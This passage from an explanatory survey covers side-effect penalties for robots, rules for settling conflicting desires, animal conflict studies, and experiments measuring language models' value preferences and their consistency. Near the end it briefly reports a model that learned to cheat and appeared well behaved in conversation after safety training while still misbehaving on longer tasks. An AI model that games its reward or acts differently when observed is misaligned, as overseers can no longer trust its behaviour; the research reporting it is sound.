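Turner, whose argument about reward appeared earlier, and his colleagues proposed a broader measure in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019). In *attainable utility preservation*, the designer picks a set of extra reward functions and penalises the robot for changing how well it *could* do on them:

penalty = average over the extra rewards *r* of |V*r*(baseline) − V*r*(now)|.

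V*r* is the most reward of type *r* that the robot could collect from that situation. Suppose the extra rewards are for reaching the window, stacking chairs and having a smooth table. A permanent scratch leaves the first two values unchanged and reduces the third from 1 to 0, so the penalty is one third. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) reports that, surprisingly, the method produced careful and effective behaviour in gridworlds, which are tiny worlds made of squares, even when the extra rewards were random. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) explains that this works because an action with large effects on many different objectives probably has a large effect on the one people care about.

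Krakovna and colleagues compared the measures in gridworlds. Relative reachability and attainable utility both avoided interference, offsetting and indifference to the amount of damage, provided they used the stepwise baseline. The researchers don't claim to have solved the problem, since there may be bad incentives they didn't consider.

One drawback of attainable utility is that it penalizes improvements as well as losses. If unlocking a cupboard raises one of three values from 0.2 to 0.8, the robot receives a penalty of 0.2 for becoming more capable. That may be welcome when people want to limit a machine's power, but it can discourage harmless preparation. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) raises the more basic objection that the method protects the agent's own options. The method in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) does too, through an additional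 reward. A scratch on the back of a wardrobe may not affect anything the robot could do later, and attainable utility does not penalize it if none of the extra rewards concerns varnish.

Limiting the robot's influence directly doesn't avoid such problems. Amodei and colleagues considered penalising *empowerment*, which measures how much an agent's choices can affect what happens next. They wanted to discourage a cleaning robot from taking a bucket of water into a room full of electronics, even if it didn't intend to spill any. But a button that cuts the power to a million houses counts as only one bit of empowerment, because the agent can either press it or not. A robot could also lower its empowerment by smashing a vase, since it could no longer choose to smash it later.

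Later researchers have changed several parts of these designs. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) keeps the stepwise baseline but penalises only reductions in value, so the robot wouldn't be penalised for unlocking the cupboard. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* replaces the fixed penalty weight with a weight the system adjusts as it operates, which gives formal guarantees about how often it will break a limit.

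Sandhya Saisubramanian and colleagues learn the penalty from feedback and give the task priority. The robot first finds out how well it could do the task, then reduces side effects within an allowed loss of performance, called the *slack*. In the table-moving example, leaving aside scratches, using the narrow door is worth 18, wrapping the table 16 and going through the garden 14. With a slack of less than 2, the robot must use the narrow door without wrapping the table. With a slack of 2 it can wrap the table, and with a slack of 4 it goes through the garden. The owner may find it easier to say how many minutes she would give up than how many points a scratch is worth.

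These penalties are much harder to apply outside simple environments. *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) argues that existing measures suit only relatively simple ones, such as gridworlds, because the agent must observe the state of its surroundings. A household robot never sees the whole house and couldn't list every state the house might be in.

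Language-model agents that use software tools can cause similar problems, such as deleting a file or sending a message to the wrong person. According to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), researchers have mostly tested for such side effects and have done less to train agents to avoid them. The paper compares ways of training agents on examples of what not to do. None of the trained versions learned to ask which contact the user meant when a test task left this unclear. A robot trained only on examples of damaged tables might similarly never think to ask its owner whether she minds a scratch.

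## How conflicts between desires are settled

A woman comes home and finds her brother ill. His medicine is in a locked antique cabinet. She can force the door in 1 minute and do 200 points of damage, or spend 10 minutes finding the key and do none. Each minute of delay does *c* points of harm, where *c* depends on how ill he is. She wants him to get better and the furniture to stay undamaged, but neither plan is best for both desires.

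### One cabinet, three rules

If she *weighs* her desires, she adds up the harm from each plan. The total is *c* + 200 for forcing the door and 10*c* for finding the key, so she forces the door when 9*c* is more than 200, or *c* is above about 22. If she has an *absolute ban* on damaging furniture, she rules out forcing the door before comparing the plans, and always looks for the key. If she gives *strict priority* to health, she compares the plans on health alone and considers the furniture only to break a tie. Forcing the door is 9 minutes quicker, so she forces it whenever *c* is above zero.

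| What he needs | *c* | Weighing | Ban on damage | Priority for health |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A vitamin tablet | 0.1 | Key | Key | Force |
| Something for a headache | 5 | Key | Key | Force |
| Relief from a kidney stone | 30 | Force | Key | Force |
| An injection for a severe allergic reaction | 1,000 | Force | Key | Force |

Seeing her look for the key when her brother has a headache rules out strict priority, but doesn't show whether she is weighing or obeying a ban. Seeing a hundred more headaches wouldn't help, because she would act the same way under either rule. The kidney stone case distinguishes weighing from a ban but not from strict priority, so both cases are needed to identify weighing.

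Even the whole table can't exclude every alternative. She might have a ban with an exception for emergencies, and count any *c* above 22 as an emergency. To detect this, an observer has to vary the cabinet as well as the illness. If the medicine were in a cheap cabinet and forcing it did only 18 points of damage, a person who weighs her desires against each other would force it once *c* passed 2, while a person with the emergency exception would still wait until *c* passed 22.

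Her choice also depends on the options she knows about. Suppose she realises that she can unscrew the hinges in 4 minutes without damaging anything. This costs 4*c*, which is always less than finding the key, and less than forcing the door unless *c* is above about 67. With the kidney stone, she now unscrews the hinges whether she is weighing costs or obeying a ban on damaging furniture. An observer who hasn't thought of the hinges might conclude from her refusal to use the crowbar that she would never damage furniture.

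### Where each rule goes wrong

Under strict priority, the woman would wreck an antique to get a vitamin tablet 9 minutes sooner. The lower desire matters only when two plans are exactly equal on the higher one, which almost never happens with quantities such as minutes. Saisubramanian and colleagues soften this by allowing their robots some slack. If the woman would give up as much as 50 points of health to protect the furniture, she looks for the key as long as 9*c* is no more than 50, so she no longer breaks the cabinet over a headache. But the amount of slack doesn't depend on how bad the damage is. At *c* = 6, she would do 200 points of damage to save 54 points of health.

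An absolute ban on causing damage means letting the brother die rather than damaging a door. It also provides no way to choose when every plan does some damage. If the ban covers risks too, it forbids nearly everything, since even carrying a glass of water could stain the floor. Allowing a risk of up to 2% per job avoids that problem, but over 50 jobs at 2% each, the chance of damaging something at least once is about 64%.

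Weighing puts all harms on one scale, so enough small harms can outweigh a large one. Suppose 300 people have slightly itchy eyes and the only eye drops are in the cabinet. If each minute of waiting does 0.1 units of harm to each of them, then *c* is 30 and the woman should use the crowbar, although many people would say that no number of itchy eyes justifies destroying an heirloom. Weighing also depends on good estimates. If she puts *c* at 30 and it is really 10, she causes 210 units of harm when looking for the key would have caused 100. For the same reason, anybody who wanted a household robot to break into a cabinet would only need to convince it that the case was urgent. A ban is safest where an agent's estimates are poor or easy to manipulate, as long as the designer is sure that no real emergency will require what it forbids.

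### Approach and avoidance

The three rules assume that the agent compares complete plans and then carries one out. But animals often settle a conflict while acting, as the strengths of their desires change. In the 1930s and 1940s, the psychologist Neal Miller studied hungry rats that had learned to run down a short alley for food and had then received an electric shock at the end. *Neal E. Miller*, a memoir by his former student Coons (2014), reports that the rats tended to go part of the way and stop, and that they stopped farther from the food when the shock had been stronger.

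Miller explained this with two *gradients*. The tendency to approach the food grows as the rat gets nearer, and so does the tendency to avoid it, but avoidance grows faster. Suppose that at distance *d* from the food

approach = 10 − 0.5*d*

avoidance = 14 − 1.5*d*.

At a distance of 8, approach is 6 and avoidance is 2, so the rat moves forward. At a distance of 2, approach is 9 and avoidance is 11, so it backs away. The two are equal at a distance of 4, where the rat stops. If approach had the steeper gradient instead, the rat would not settle where the two are equal, because once it passed that point, each step forward would increase approach more than avoidance.

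The usual explanation for the difference in steepness is that hunger comes from the rat's own body and stays with it everywhere, whereas the sights and smells at the end of the alley set off its fear. In another experiment, Miller showed that a place can come to set off fear. He shocked rats in the white half of a box until they learned to run into the black half. When he later shut them in the white half without shocking them, escape was enough of a reward for them to learn to turn a small wheel that opened the door.

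The table shows what the gradients imply for helping the rat reach its food, either by making it hungrier or by making it less afraid.

| Change | Approach | Avoidance | Where it stops | Strength of avoidance there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 − 0.5*d* | 14 − 1.5*d* | *d* = 4 | 8 |
| Hungrier | 12 − 0.5*d* | 14 − 1.5*d* | *d* = 2 | 11 |
| Less afraid | 10 − 0.5*d* | 12 − 1.5*d* | *d* = 2 | 9 |

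Calming the rat and tempting it both bring it closer to the place it fears, which leaves it more anxious than before. Coons calls this a seeming paradox that agrees with Freud. With these numbers, both changes bring the rat to the same place, but calming it leaves it less anxious there than tempting it does.

A conflict between two attractions is easier to settle than one between two aversions. A rat halfway between two dishes of food, 10 steps apart, feels a pull of 7.5 toward each. If it takes one step left, the pull toward the left dish rises to 8 and the pull toward the right dish falls to 7, so it keeps going left. A rat halfway between two places where it has received shocks, 8 steps apart, feels a push of 8 away from each. If it takes one step left, the push from the left rises to 9.5 and the push from the right falls to 6.5, so it goes back to the middle.

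Miller also used the gradients to explain why people redirect a blocked desire, which Freud called *displacement*. A child who loves climbing on the dining table but has been scolded for it may start climbing on a garden bench instead. The bench has to be similar enough to the table to attract her but different enough not to remind her of the scolding. If *d* now stands for how different an object is from the table, approach exceeds avoidance by *d* − 4, and the gap widens until avoidance reaches zero at about *d* = 9.3. Beyond that point, greater difference only makes an object less attractive. Three studies in 1952 confirmed predictions of this kind.

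The rat that stops at *d* = 4 shows a drawback of settling conflicts step by step. It is hungry and frightened, whereas a rat that weighed the whole trip in advance would either have eaten or have stayed at the far end of the alley, where it has little to fear. People can get stuck in the same way. Suppose the woman decides to force the cabinet for the kidney stone, but loses her nerve with the crowbar against the wood and hesitates for 5 minutes before forcing it. Her total is 6 × 30 + 200 = 380, which is worse than the 300 for going straight for the key.

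### Competing needs

An agent can also fail by changing its mind too often. For example, an animal's hunger and thirst might both be at 10, with food and water some distance apart. Each mouthful lowers one need by 1, each walk raises both needs by 1, and the animal always acts on the greater need. It starts at the water and drinks, which leaves thirst at 9 and hunger at 10. It walks to the food, arriving with thirst at 10 and hunger at 11, and takes a bite. Both needs are back at 10. If it goes on like this, it will keep walking back and forth without becoming any less hungry or thirsty. If it took five mouthfuls at each stop instead, both needs would be down to 6 after its first visit to the food.

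Aristotle asked whether a person equally hungry and thirsty would stay stuck between food and drink, and later philosophers replaced the person with a donkey, known as Buridan's ass. Richman, Ticea and colleagues (2023) tested this in mice in *Neural landscape diffusion resolves conflicts between needs across time*. They deprived 15 mice of both food and water and held each one's head in place in front of two spouts. A particular smell meant that a reward was available, and the mouse's first lick decided whether it got water or salted liquid food. The mice made hundreds of choices in a session.

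The mice chose the same reward many times in a row and then suddenly switched. They did not get stuck, satisfy one need completely before turning to the other, alternate regularly or choose at random. When the two needs were about equal, a mouse repeated its last choice more than 90% of the time, and the best-fitting curve implies an average run of about 16 choices. Relative need affected the choices, but a mouse's previous choice predicted its next one better than its needs did.

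In the second before the smell arrived, about 20% of the neurons that Richman and colleagues recorded carried information about which reward the mouse would choose. The mouse had therefore usually chosen a reward before it knew that any was available. When the researchers used light to activate neurons that produce thirst, hungry mice sometimes switched from food to water and kept choosing water for at least 10 seconds after the light went off. At other times, the same stimulation had no visible effect.

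One model treats the state of the brain as a ball moving in a landscape with two hollows, one for food and one for water. The greater the need, the deeper its hollow. Random jolts keep the ball moving and sometimes carry it over the ridge into the other hollow. If the jolts are too strong for the landscape, the animal keeps switching, and if they are too weak, it stays with one need long after the other has become more pressing. The model also implies that a mouse is more likely to switch the longer it has to wait between choices, and mice did behave this way.

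These results are hard to reconcile with any rule that picks an action from the current strength of two desires alone, because the same needs led to different choices depending on what the mouse had just been doing and on chance. But this method suits hunger and thirst unusually well, since an animal that drinks now can eat in ten minutes. In some conflicts, acting on one desire means giving up the other. People have other ways to avoid dithering, such as forming an intention and not reconsidering it.

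### The robot nursemaid

The woman looking for the key also has a ringing telephone and a pan on the stove, and deciding which problem to deal with takes time. At *c* = 30, three minutes of careful weighing loses her 90 points. Sloman, who argued that motives need no expected reward, worked on this difficulty with Luc Beaudoin. Their *A Proposal for a Study of Motive Processing* (1991) describes a program that would act as nursemaid to a group of robot babies. The babies can fall into ditches, run out of battery, get ill, or start hitting one another when more than three share an area. Simple robot nannies send the nursemaid reports and carry out its orders.

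The nursemaid would judge each motive by its importance, its urgency, what satisfying it would take and whether the moment is a good one. Beaudoin and Sloman distinguish *gradual* urgency, as when a student loses 5 points for every day an essay is late, from *terminal* urgency, where the goal is out of reach after a certain time, as when a traveller has a train to catch. The formula for the cabinet covers only gradual urgency. If the medicine is useless after 8 minutes, the 10-minute search for the key achieves nothing. Urgency also doesn't always rise steadily. Someone who misses the season for planting seeds has less reason to hurry until the next one.

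Judging every motive in this way would use up all the nursemaid's time. Each report therefore has an *insistence* score, a quick, rough measure of importance and urgency combined. A filter blocks reports that score too low, and the threshold rises when the nursemaid is busy with something important.

In Beaudoin and Sloman's example, the nursemaid receives a report of overcrowding with an insistence of 3, then one about a baby's low battery with an insistence of 4. It deals with the overcrowding first by having a nanny move a baby to another area. It has just started on the battery when it notices that an older baby has disappeared. This problem has an insistence of 5 and interrupts the work on the battery. The nursemaid asks every nanny what she can see, makes a note to send out a search if the baby doesn't turn up, and goes back to the battery. Meanwhile, it overlooks another baby whose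 battery is also running down.

That oversight is part of the design, because a filter fast enough to be useful will sometimes make mistakes. The nursemaid would behave like the animal walking between food and water if the threshold were too low, and would finish tidying while a baby rolled into a ditch if it were too high. The proposal included no results, so it isn't evidence of how well such a compromise works. Unlike the three rules for the cabinet, it allows for a desire to lose because the agent never considers it, a possibility Sinhababu's work on attention also suggests.

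A motive can also persist after the agent has rejected it. In Sloman's theory of emotion, a motive's insistence, or its tendency to interrupt thought, is separate from the agent's considered judgement. For example, someone in love may decide not to telephone but still think about it all evening.

### One learner or several

Baldassarre and colleagues list choosing between desires as an open problem for robots, such as one that must keep its battery charged while it sorts fruit. The usual method in reinforcement learning is to combine all the agent's needs into one reward, which fixes the trade-offs between them before learning begins. Engineers can instead give each need its own learner and settle conflicts when the agent has to act. Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022) compared the two methods in *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*.

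The simulated animal lived on a grid with four resources, each concentrated in a different place. It had four internal levels, such as food and water, which started at 0.5, had a set point of 5 and fell by 0.004 with every step. It could see the nine squares around it and its own four levels. In one version, a single neural network learned from Keramati and Gutkin's reward, the reduction in a drive that combines all four needs. In the other, each need had a separate network that learned only from changes in that need. Each of these four networks scored every possible move, and the animal made the move with the highest total score. The two versions had the same number of adjustable connections, about 1.09 million.

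Adding scores avoids the accident in the hall, where a robot hit a lamp because it averaged the safe routes on either side. Suppose one learner gives 5 to passing on the left and 3 to passing on the right, another gives the reverse, and both give −10 to going straight ahead. The totals are 8, 8 and −20, so the robot goes round the lamp.

Both versions began by moving at random, and the researchers varied how long random moves took to fall to 1%. The single learner did better when this period was longer, up to the maximum of 10,000 steps. The separate learners matched or beat the best single learners even when it lasted only one step. Dulberg and colleagues suggest that disagreements among the separate learners led them to explore. When the animal went looking for water, the food network learned about places it would never have steered the animal to.

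Halfway through a run of 30,000 steps, the researchers fixed one of the four levels at 20, far above anything the animal had experienced, and its actions could no longer change that level. The single learner lost control of the other three levels and didn't clearly recover, whereas the separate learners kept them steady. A later paper by the same team, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt in complex changing worlds* (2023), reports similar advantages in various simulated environments and finds that separate learners coped well as the number of needs increased.

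These were simple worlds in which each resource affected only one need, so they may hide weaknesses of separate learners. Each network estimates future rewards as though it will choose every move after the current one, an assumption that is wrong whenever the others outvote it. Adding the scores also gives more weight to learners with larger rewards, so one whose rewards happen to be ten times larger will win nearly every vote. A designer could instead let the furniture learner veto moves, or consult the health learner first and the others only to break ties. Dulberg and colleagues propose that a further learner could adjust how much each need counts as circumstances change.

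### What remains of the losing desire

When the woman decides to force the cabinet, she still wants to keep it undamaged. Bernard Williams argued in the 1960s that conflicts between obligations are similar. A person can regret the desire or obligation she didn't act on, even if she is sure that she chose correctly. Williams thought that a theory that cancels the overridden obligation leaves out part of moral life.

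In an example from Joel Feinberg, a hiker caught in a blizzard breaks into a locked cabin and burns the owner's furniture to stay alive. Almost everybody thinks that he is right to do so and that he owes the owner compensation. This suggests that the owner's claim still has force after it is outweighed, since it would otherwise be hard to see why he owes her anything.

Philosophers who think that nothing remains can explain both reactions differently. R. M. Hare thought that well-brought-up people acquire strong attachments to simple rules, and that it is good for them to feel bad when they break one, even when breaking it is right. The feeling is then evidence of a useful upbringing, not of an unmet obligation. Compensation may be a matter of who should bear a cost. The hiker got the benefit, so it is fair for him to pay even though he wronged no one. This explanation of compensation seems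 stronger for strangers' cabins than for the woman's own heirloom, since she has nobody to compensate but may still spend a weekend repairing the door.

The three rules also make different predictions about that weekend. A person who weighs her desires still values the cabinet after damaging it, so she will repair it if the improvement is worth more to her than the time. A person who gives health strict priority will repair it when nobody's health is at stake. A ban on *causing* damage gives no motive to repair damage already done. If someone overrode such a ban in a robot during an emergency, the robot might afterwards avoid scratching the broken door but leave it unrepaired.

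### Desires that resist comparison

The numbers for the cabinet rest on the assumption that damage to furniture and delay in treating an illness can be measured on one scale. Suppose instead that the flat is flooding and the woman has time to save either her grandmother's table or her brother's paintings. Neither seems better to her. If the two were equally good, a small bonus should decide it, so remembering a £20 note in the table drawer should lead her to save the table. Most people in her position would find that the £20 made no difference.

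Joseph Raz took this pattern to be the mark of incomparable values, where neither option is better and the two are not equal. He also thought that refusing some comparisons is part of caring about certain things. On his view, someone willing to put a price on a friendship lacks the attitude that friendship requires.

Ruth Chang accepts that the table and the paintings are not equal and that neither is better, but denies that they are incomparable. She argues that if the paintings were already ruined, the table would plainly be the better thing to save. If the paintings' condition were then improved in small steps, it would be odd for any one step to make the two incomparable. Chang concludes that there is a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal, which she calls being *on a par*. Her argument does show that health and furniture can sometimes be compared, since nobody hesitates between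 a child's life and a cabinet door. It is doubtful that it shows more, because many small steps can cross a boundary that no single step seems to cross, as when a man goes bald one hair at a time.

Other philosophers deny that the £20 example shows anything so unusual. One of the two may be better, and the woman may not know which. Or, as John Broome argues, "better" may be a vague word, like "bald", with no definite answer in borderline cases. On the first view she has a reason to keep thinking, if the water is rising slowly enough to give her time, but on the second more thought would not help her.

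Beaudoin and Sloman defend incomparability as a fact about how minds work. They describe an administrator who will not tolerate unjustified discrimination and opposes any proposal that involves it. He needs no number to act this way, though one could describe him as giving discrimination an enormous negative value. They also argue that a person may rank some goals by what they do for her health and others by what they do for her friendships, with no way to convert one ranking into the other. They add that a common scale would make preferences transitive, so that anyone who preferred A to B and B to C would prefer A to C, but people's preferences are not always transitive. This last argument is weaker than the others, because intransitive choices could also come from mistakes or from noticing different features in different comparisons.

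An agent that cannot compare two options risks making a series of trades that leaves it worse off. The woman might swap the table and the £20 for the paintings, since neither option is better, and later swap the paintings for the table alone, for the same reason. She would then have lost £20 and gained nothing. She can avoid this by remembering what she has given up and refusing anything worse.

A robot that gives each outcome a single score never faces this difficulty, because one score is always higher unless the two are equal. But if its owner cannot rank the table and the paintings, no set of scores can represent her preferences. The robot will either clearly prefer one or treat them as so nearly equal that £20 decides between them. It could instead keep several scores for each outcome, act on its own when one option is at least as good on all of them, and otherwise ask her. In a flood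 there may be no time to ask, so the designer would still have to choose what the robot saves first.

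## What language models and household robots do when values conflict

A household robot enters a hallway where water has spilled and a woman is crouching against the wall, crying. It can mop up before anybody slips, or try to comfort her. *Robot Values* (Han, Kim and Jo, 2026) uses this scene to introduce a collection of 8,707 home scenes in which every available action is reasonable but serves a different value. Researchers in this area usually use "values" to mean broad desires, such as those for safety, privacy or order.

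### Choosing for a robot at home

The tests use no moving robot. They give a vision-language model, which takes in both pictures and text, a picture from a robot's viewpoint, a description of the robot's task and a list of about seven actions. In one scene, the robot is clearing a storage area when the owner stops to look through a box of mementos. Language models wrote the scenes, using details of real survey respondents from 64 countries. A language model also predicted how the people affected would react to each action, then decided which value the action served.

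Han and colleagues tested ten models that roboticists use, giving each scene five times with the actions in a different order. They ranked the values with the *Bradley–Terry* model, which gives each value a score. If two values have scores *a* and *b*, the first wins with probability

e^*a* / (e^*a* + e^*b*).

If safety scored 1 and privacy scored 0, for example, a model would choose safety about 73% of the time. Safety and accommodation (fitting in with people's routines) scored high, while privacy and the protection of sensitive information scored low for many models. But Han and colleagues had already filtered out actions that overlooked major safety concerns. The ranking therefore shows what the models prefer among fairly safe actions, not whether they would endanger someone to protect that person's privacy.

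The researchers then told the models to put a particular value first. When that value matched a model's usual choice, the model picked a correct action 65–80% of the time. When the value conflicted with its usual choice, it did so only 13–25% of the time. Picking at random would have scored about 20%. A model that ignored the instruction and always repeated its usual choice would have scored 100% in the first case and 0% in the second. So the models sometimes abandoned their usual action, because of the instruction or inconsistency, but they seldom chose a correct one instead. Misunderstanding the actions explains only part of this. Even when a model could correctly identify the value an action served, it succeeded in only 16–29% of the conflicting cases.

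Further training on these scenes raised one model's accuracy in conflicting cases from 18% to 78%, but its accuracy on a separate test with written answers rose only from 48% to 53.5%. Most of the ten models are small, with 2 to 8 billion adjustable connections, and larger ones may follow such instructions better. With the models as tested, an owner who told her robot to put privacy first couldn't rely on it to leave the box of mementos alone.

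### Fitting a utility function

A ranking of a few household values doesn't show whether all of a model's preferences fit together. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested this by trying to fit a *utility function*, which gives every outcome a number so that preferred outcomes have higher numbers. They tested 23 language models as follows:

1. They wrote 500 short outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty.
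2. They showed a model two outcomes, labelled A and B, and asked which it would prefer. In most experiments, they asked ten times in each order.
3. They recorded how often the model chose each outcome.
4. They gave each outcome an average utility, μ, and a variance, σ², and adjusted these numbers until they predicted the recorded choices as well as possible.
5. They picked new pairs whose averages were close and whose outcomes had appeared in few comparisons, and repeated the process.
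6. They checked the predictions against comparisons they had not used for the fit.

The predicted chance that the model chooses *x* over *y* is

Φ((μ*x* − μ*y*) / √(σ²*x* + σ²*y*)),

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a number. Suppose an undamaged table has an average of 1 and a variance of 0.36, and finishing ten minutes sooner has an average of 0 and a variance of 0.64. The difference between the averages is 1 and the square root is also 1, so the model should choose the undamaged table Φ(1), or 84%, of the time. Adding 5 to both averages would change nothing, because only the difference matters.

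The fit was better for larger models. Among the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Mazeika and colleagues also asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire in a given museum. The largest models named the option with their highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. The utilities therefore help predict answers outside the A-or-B format, though they leave many unexplained.

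The best-known results concern exchange rates between goods. For *N* units of a good, Mazeika and colleagues fitted the curve

utility = *a* ln *N* + *b*.

If two goods both have an *a* of 1 and the second has a *b* that is 2.3 higher, ten units of the first are worth one of the second, because ln 10 is about 2.3. By this calculation, OpenAI's GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, although it might deny this preference if asked directly. The calculation assumes that the model's one-letter answers about saving lives reflect how much it values those lives.

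### Order and wording

Mazeika and colleagues checked whether superficial changes to their questions affected the utilities of GPT-4o and its smaller version. They translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, relabelled the options and put the questions after long passages of code. The rankings stayed highly correlated across these changes.

The order of the options mattered more. GPT-4o answered "A" when choosing between $3,000 and a car, and answered "A" again after the options were swapped. It chose $10,000 over the car in both orders, and the car over $1,000 in both orders. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that models use "always A" to express indifference. They count such answers as a 50–50 split, which greatly improves the fit. But a model with a slight preference for the car and a stronger tendency to answer "A" would give the same answers, so the example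 shows only that any preference is weak.

*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) applies a stricter standard, under which a model whose choice flips with the order or labels of the options is responding to surface form rather than expressing a preference. In its tests of 30 models on choices between earlier and later rewards, new labels barely changed most models' choices at some time horizons, but several model families became less stable at others.

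*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) describes a further check, which is to offer a model the same outcome under two labels. If A and B are both "the table stays undamaged", the model should give the two labels equal probability and give no probability to any other answer. Forced choices hide any probability the model would give to other answers, because they don't let it decline. *Mind the Gap* (2026) therefore adds two answers to the usual pair, one for an equal preference and one for "depends" or "cannot decide". If a robot could say it was undecided between saving the table and saving the paintings in a flood, its owner would at least know that she needed to choose.

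### Ladders and cycles

If a robot prefers an undamaged table to a quick finish, and it likes views, it should also prefer an undamaged table with a better view of the garden to the quick finish. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, used this idea to retest some of the outcomes from *Utility Engineering*. They had a language model turn each outcome into a "ladder" of seven versions, from worst to best, and kept 100 ladders after checking that each step was an improvement. They then compared each version with 30 fixed alternatives, 20 times each.

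As the versions improve, the share of wins against a given alternative should never fall. Shares of 10%, 20%, 35%, 50%, 65%, 75% and 90% pass this test, but if the fifth share were 48%, the whole ladder would fail against that alternative. On average, the 16 model configurations passed 59.5% of the time. Yet when choosing between two versions from the same ladder, the models picked the better one about 97% of the time, so they could distinguish better versions from worse ones but didn't reliably apply that distinction in their other choices.

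The table shows pass rates for three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and for Anthropic's Opus 4.6, with and without time to reason before answering.

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |

Mini scores higher than the full-size GPT-5.4 in both columns, which counts against the claim in *Utility Engineering* that coherence grows with scale. Reasoning raised the scores of all four of these models, but it lowered the score of another model, GLM-4.5, from 79.5% to 70.7%. The models were least consistent about personal freedom and religion and most consistent about life and species. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that the models reproduce the disagreements in human writing on contested subjects.

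Even a dip of two percentage points fails a ladder that otherwise rises steadily, but a flat line passes. A model that always chose the alternative, however good the ladder version became, would therefore score 100%. This matters for Opus 4.6, which wrote the ladders and had the highest score in the study, with notably flat curves.

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, looked for a reason for such inconsistencies. They asked seven freely downloadable models to compare every pair of 50 items in each of four sets: jokes, people a runaway car might kill, American cities by population, and isotopes by half-life. They varied the wording and the order. If a model with a single ranking and the same kind of random noise for every item chose A over B 70% of the time and B over C 60% of the time, it would have to choose A over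 C at least 70% of the time. The models broke this rule more often than chance would explain, even when the wording and order stayed fixed.

Breaking the rule doesn't by itself refute the fit in *Utility Engineering*, which allows some outcomes to be noisier than others. An outcome with very high variance will win close to half its comparisons with anything, and that alone can break the rule. A full cycle of preferences is harder to explain. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B sacrificed a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

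Chawla and colleagues propose that a model has several consistent rankings and that each answer draws on one of them. Suppose a robot uses these three equally often:

- safety, then furniture, then speed
- furniture, then speed, then safety
- speed, then safety, then furniture

Safety ranks above furniture in the first and third rankings, furniture above speed in the first and second, and speed above safety in the second and third. Each of these preferences therefore holds two thirds of the time, and together they form a cycle, although every ranking is consistent. An owner who saw only the averages would know little about what the robot would do on a particular evening.

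A mixture of rankings often predicted new choices better than a single one. Explaining choices about the runaway car took about 1 ranking for Google's Gemma 4 31B and nearly 5 for DeepSeek-R1 14B, compared with 2.6 for people. But needing more rankings doesn't necessarily mean that a model has different values, since one model also needed nearly five to explain its answers about city populations, which have only one correct order. Chawla and colleagues say only that the models behave *as if* they had several rankings.

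### What models say and what they choose

People often endorse a principle and then act against it. In *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) looked for a similar gap in ten language models, including GPT-5.6 Sol. They used the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, which arranges ten basic values in a circle so that those on opposite sides tend to conflict. Each model filled in a 40-item questionnaire about these values, then answered 1,440 questions built from 36 conflicts, such as a government plan to collect everyone's data to prevent terrorism.

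In the concrete conflicts, all ten models gave relatively more weight to tradition and to caring for people close to them than they had in the questionnaire. Nine models gave relatively less weight to power and conformity, and eight gave less to concern for all people and for nature. The direction of change varied more for other values, and the models split evenly on security. The comparison is limited because there were only three basic scenarios for each pair of values, and "tradition" may mean something different in a questionnaire than in a particular dispute. GPT-4o also both wrote the questions and scored the answers, though its scores agreed with those of human judges about as well as the judges agreed with one another.

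Zhang, Xiao and colleagues also asked the models to take sides, for example as a security official or a civil-rights activist. In 93 of the 100 combinations of model and value, the value scored higher than in the neutral version when the model argued for it, and lower when the model argued against it. Han and colleagues' models followed such instructions badly, but that may be because most of the models here are far larger, and because shifting an average score by arguing for one side is easier than picking a correct action from a list of seven. Because the models were told which side to argue, their answers are also poor evidence of what they want.

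When the models had to make a binding choice under time pressure, they gave less weight to pleasure and more to security and achieving goals. When the prompt asked for a negative view of a value, some values shifted less than others. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) similarly compares stated preferences with choices in specific situations, covering morality, risk and fairness. One of its tests rewords a choice between treatment programmes to see whether mentioning lives saved changes the answer.

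In all these studies, the model describes a choice without having to do any work or deal with the result. Some evidence from agents suggests a wider gap between what models say and what they do. After safety training, the model that learned to cheat in MacDiarmid and colleagues' experiment appeared well behaved in conversation but still caused problems on longer tasks. Similarly, a robot that says it would never scratch a table may drag one across the room when it has to load a moving van quickly.

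### Stress-testing the written rules

Some developers publish a *model specification*, a document that sets out how their models should behave. If it requires a model both to follow the user's wishes and to be honest, it may not settle what the model should do when a user wants something misleading. In one test case, a user with a board meeting in 30 minutes wants a paragraph saying, without caveats, that moving to cloud computing will definitely halve costs.

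Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, generated more than 300,000 such cases. They started with 3,307 values that Anthropic's Claude models had expressed in real conversations, drew random pairs, and had language models write requests that put the two values in conflict. Some versions favoured one of the values, as the request for the board does. Twelve models answered, and Claude 4 Opus scored each answer from 0 (strongly against a value) to 6 (strongly for it).

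The measure of disagreement was the standard deviation of the models' scores. If six models scored 5 and six scored 2, the standard deviation would be 1.5, the threshold for high disagreement. More than 70,000 cases showed wide disagreement among the models. The models tended to put different values first: ethical responsibility for Claude models, emotional depth for Google's Gemini, and efficiency for the OpenAI models and xAI's Grok.

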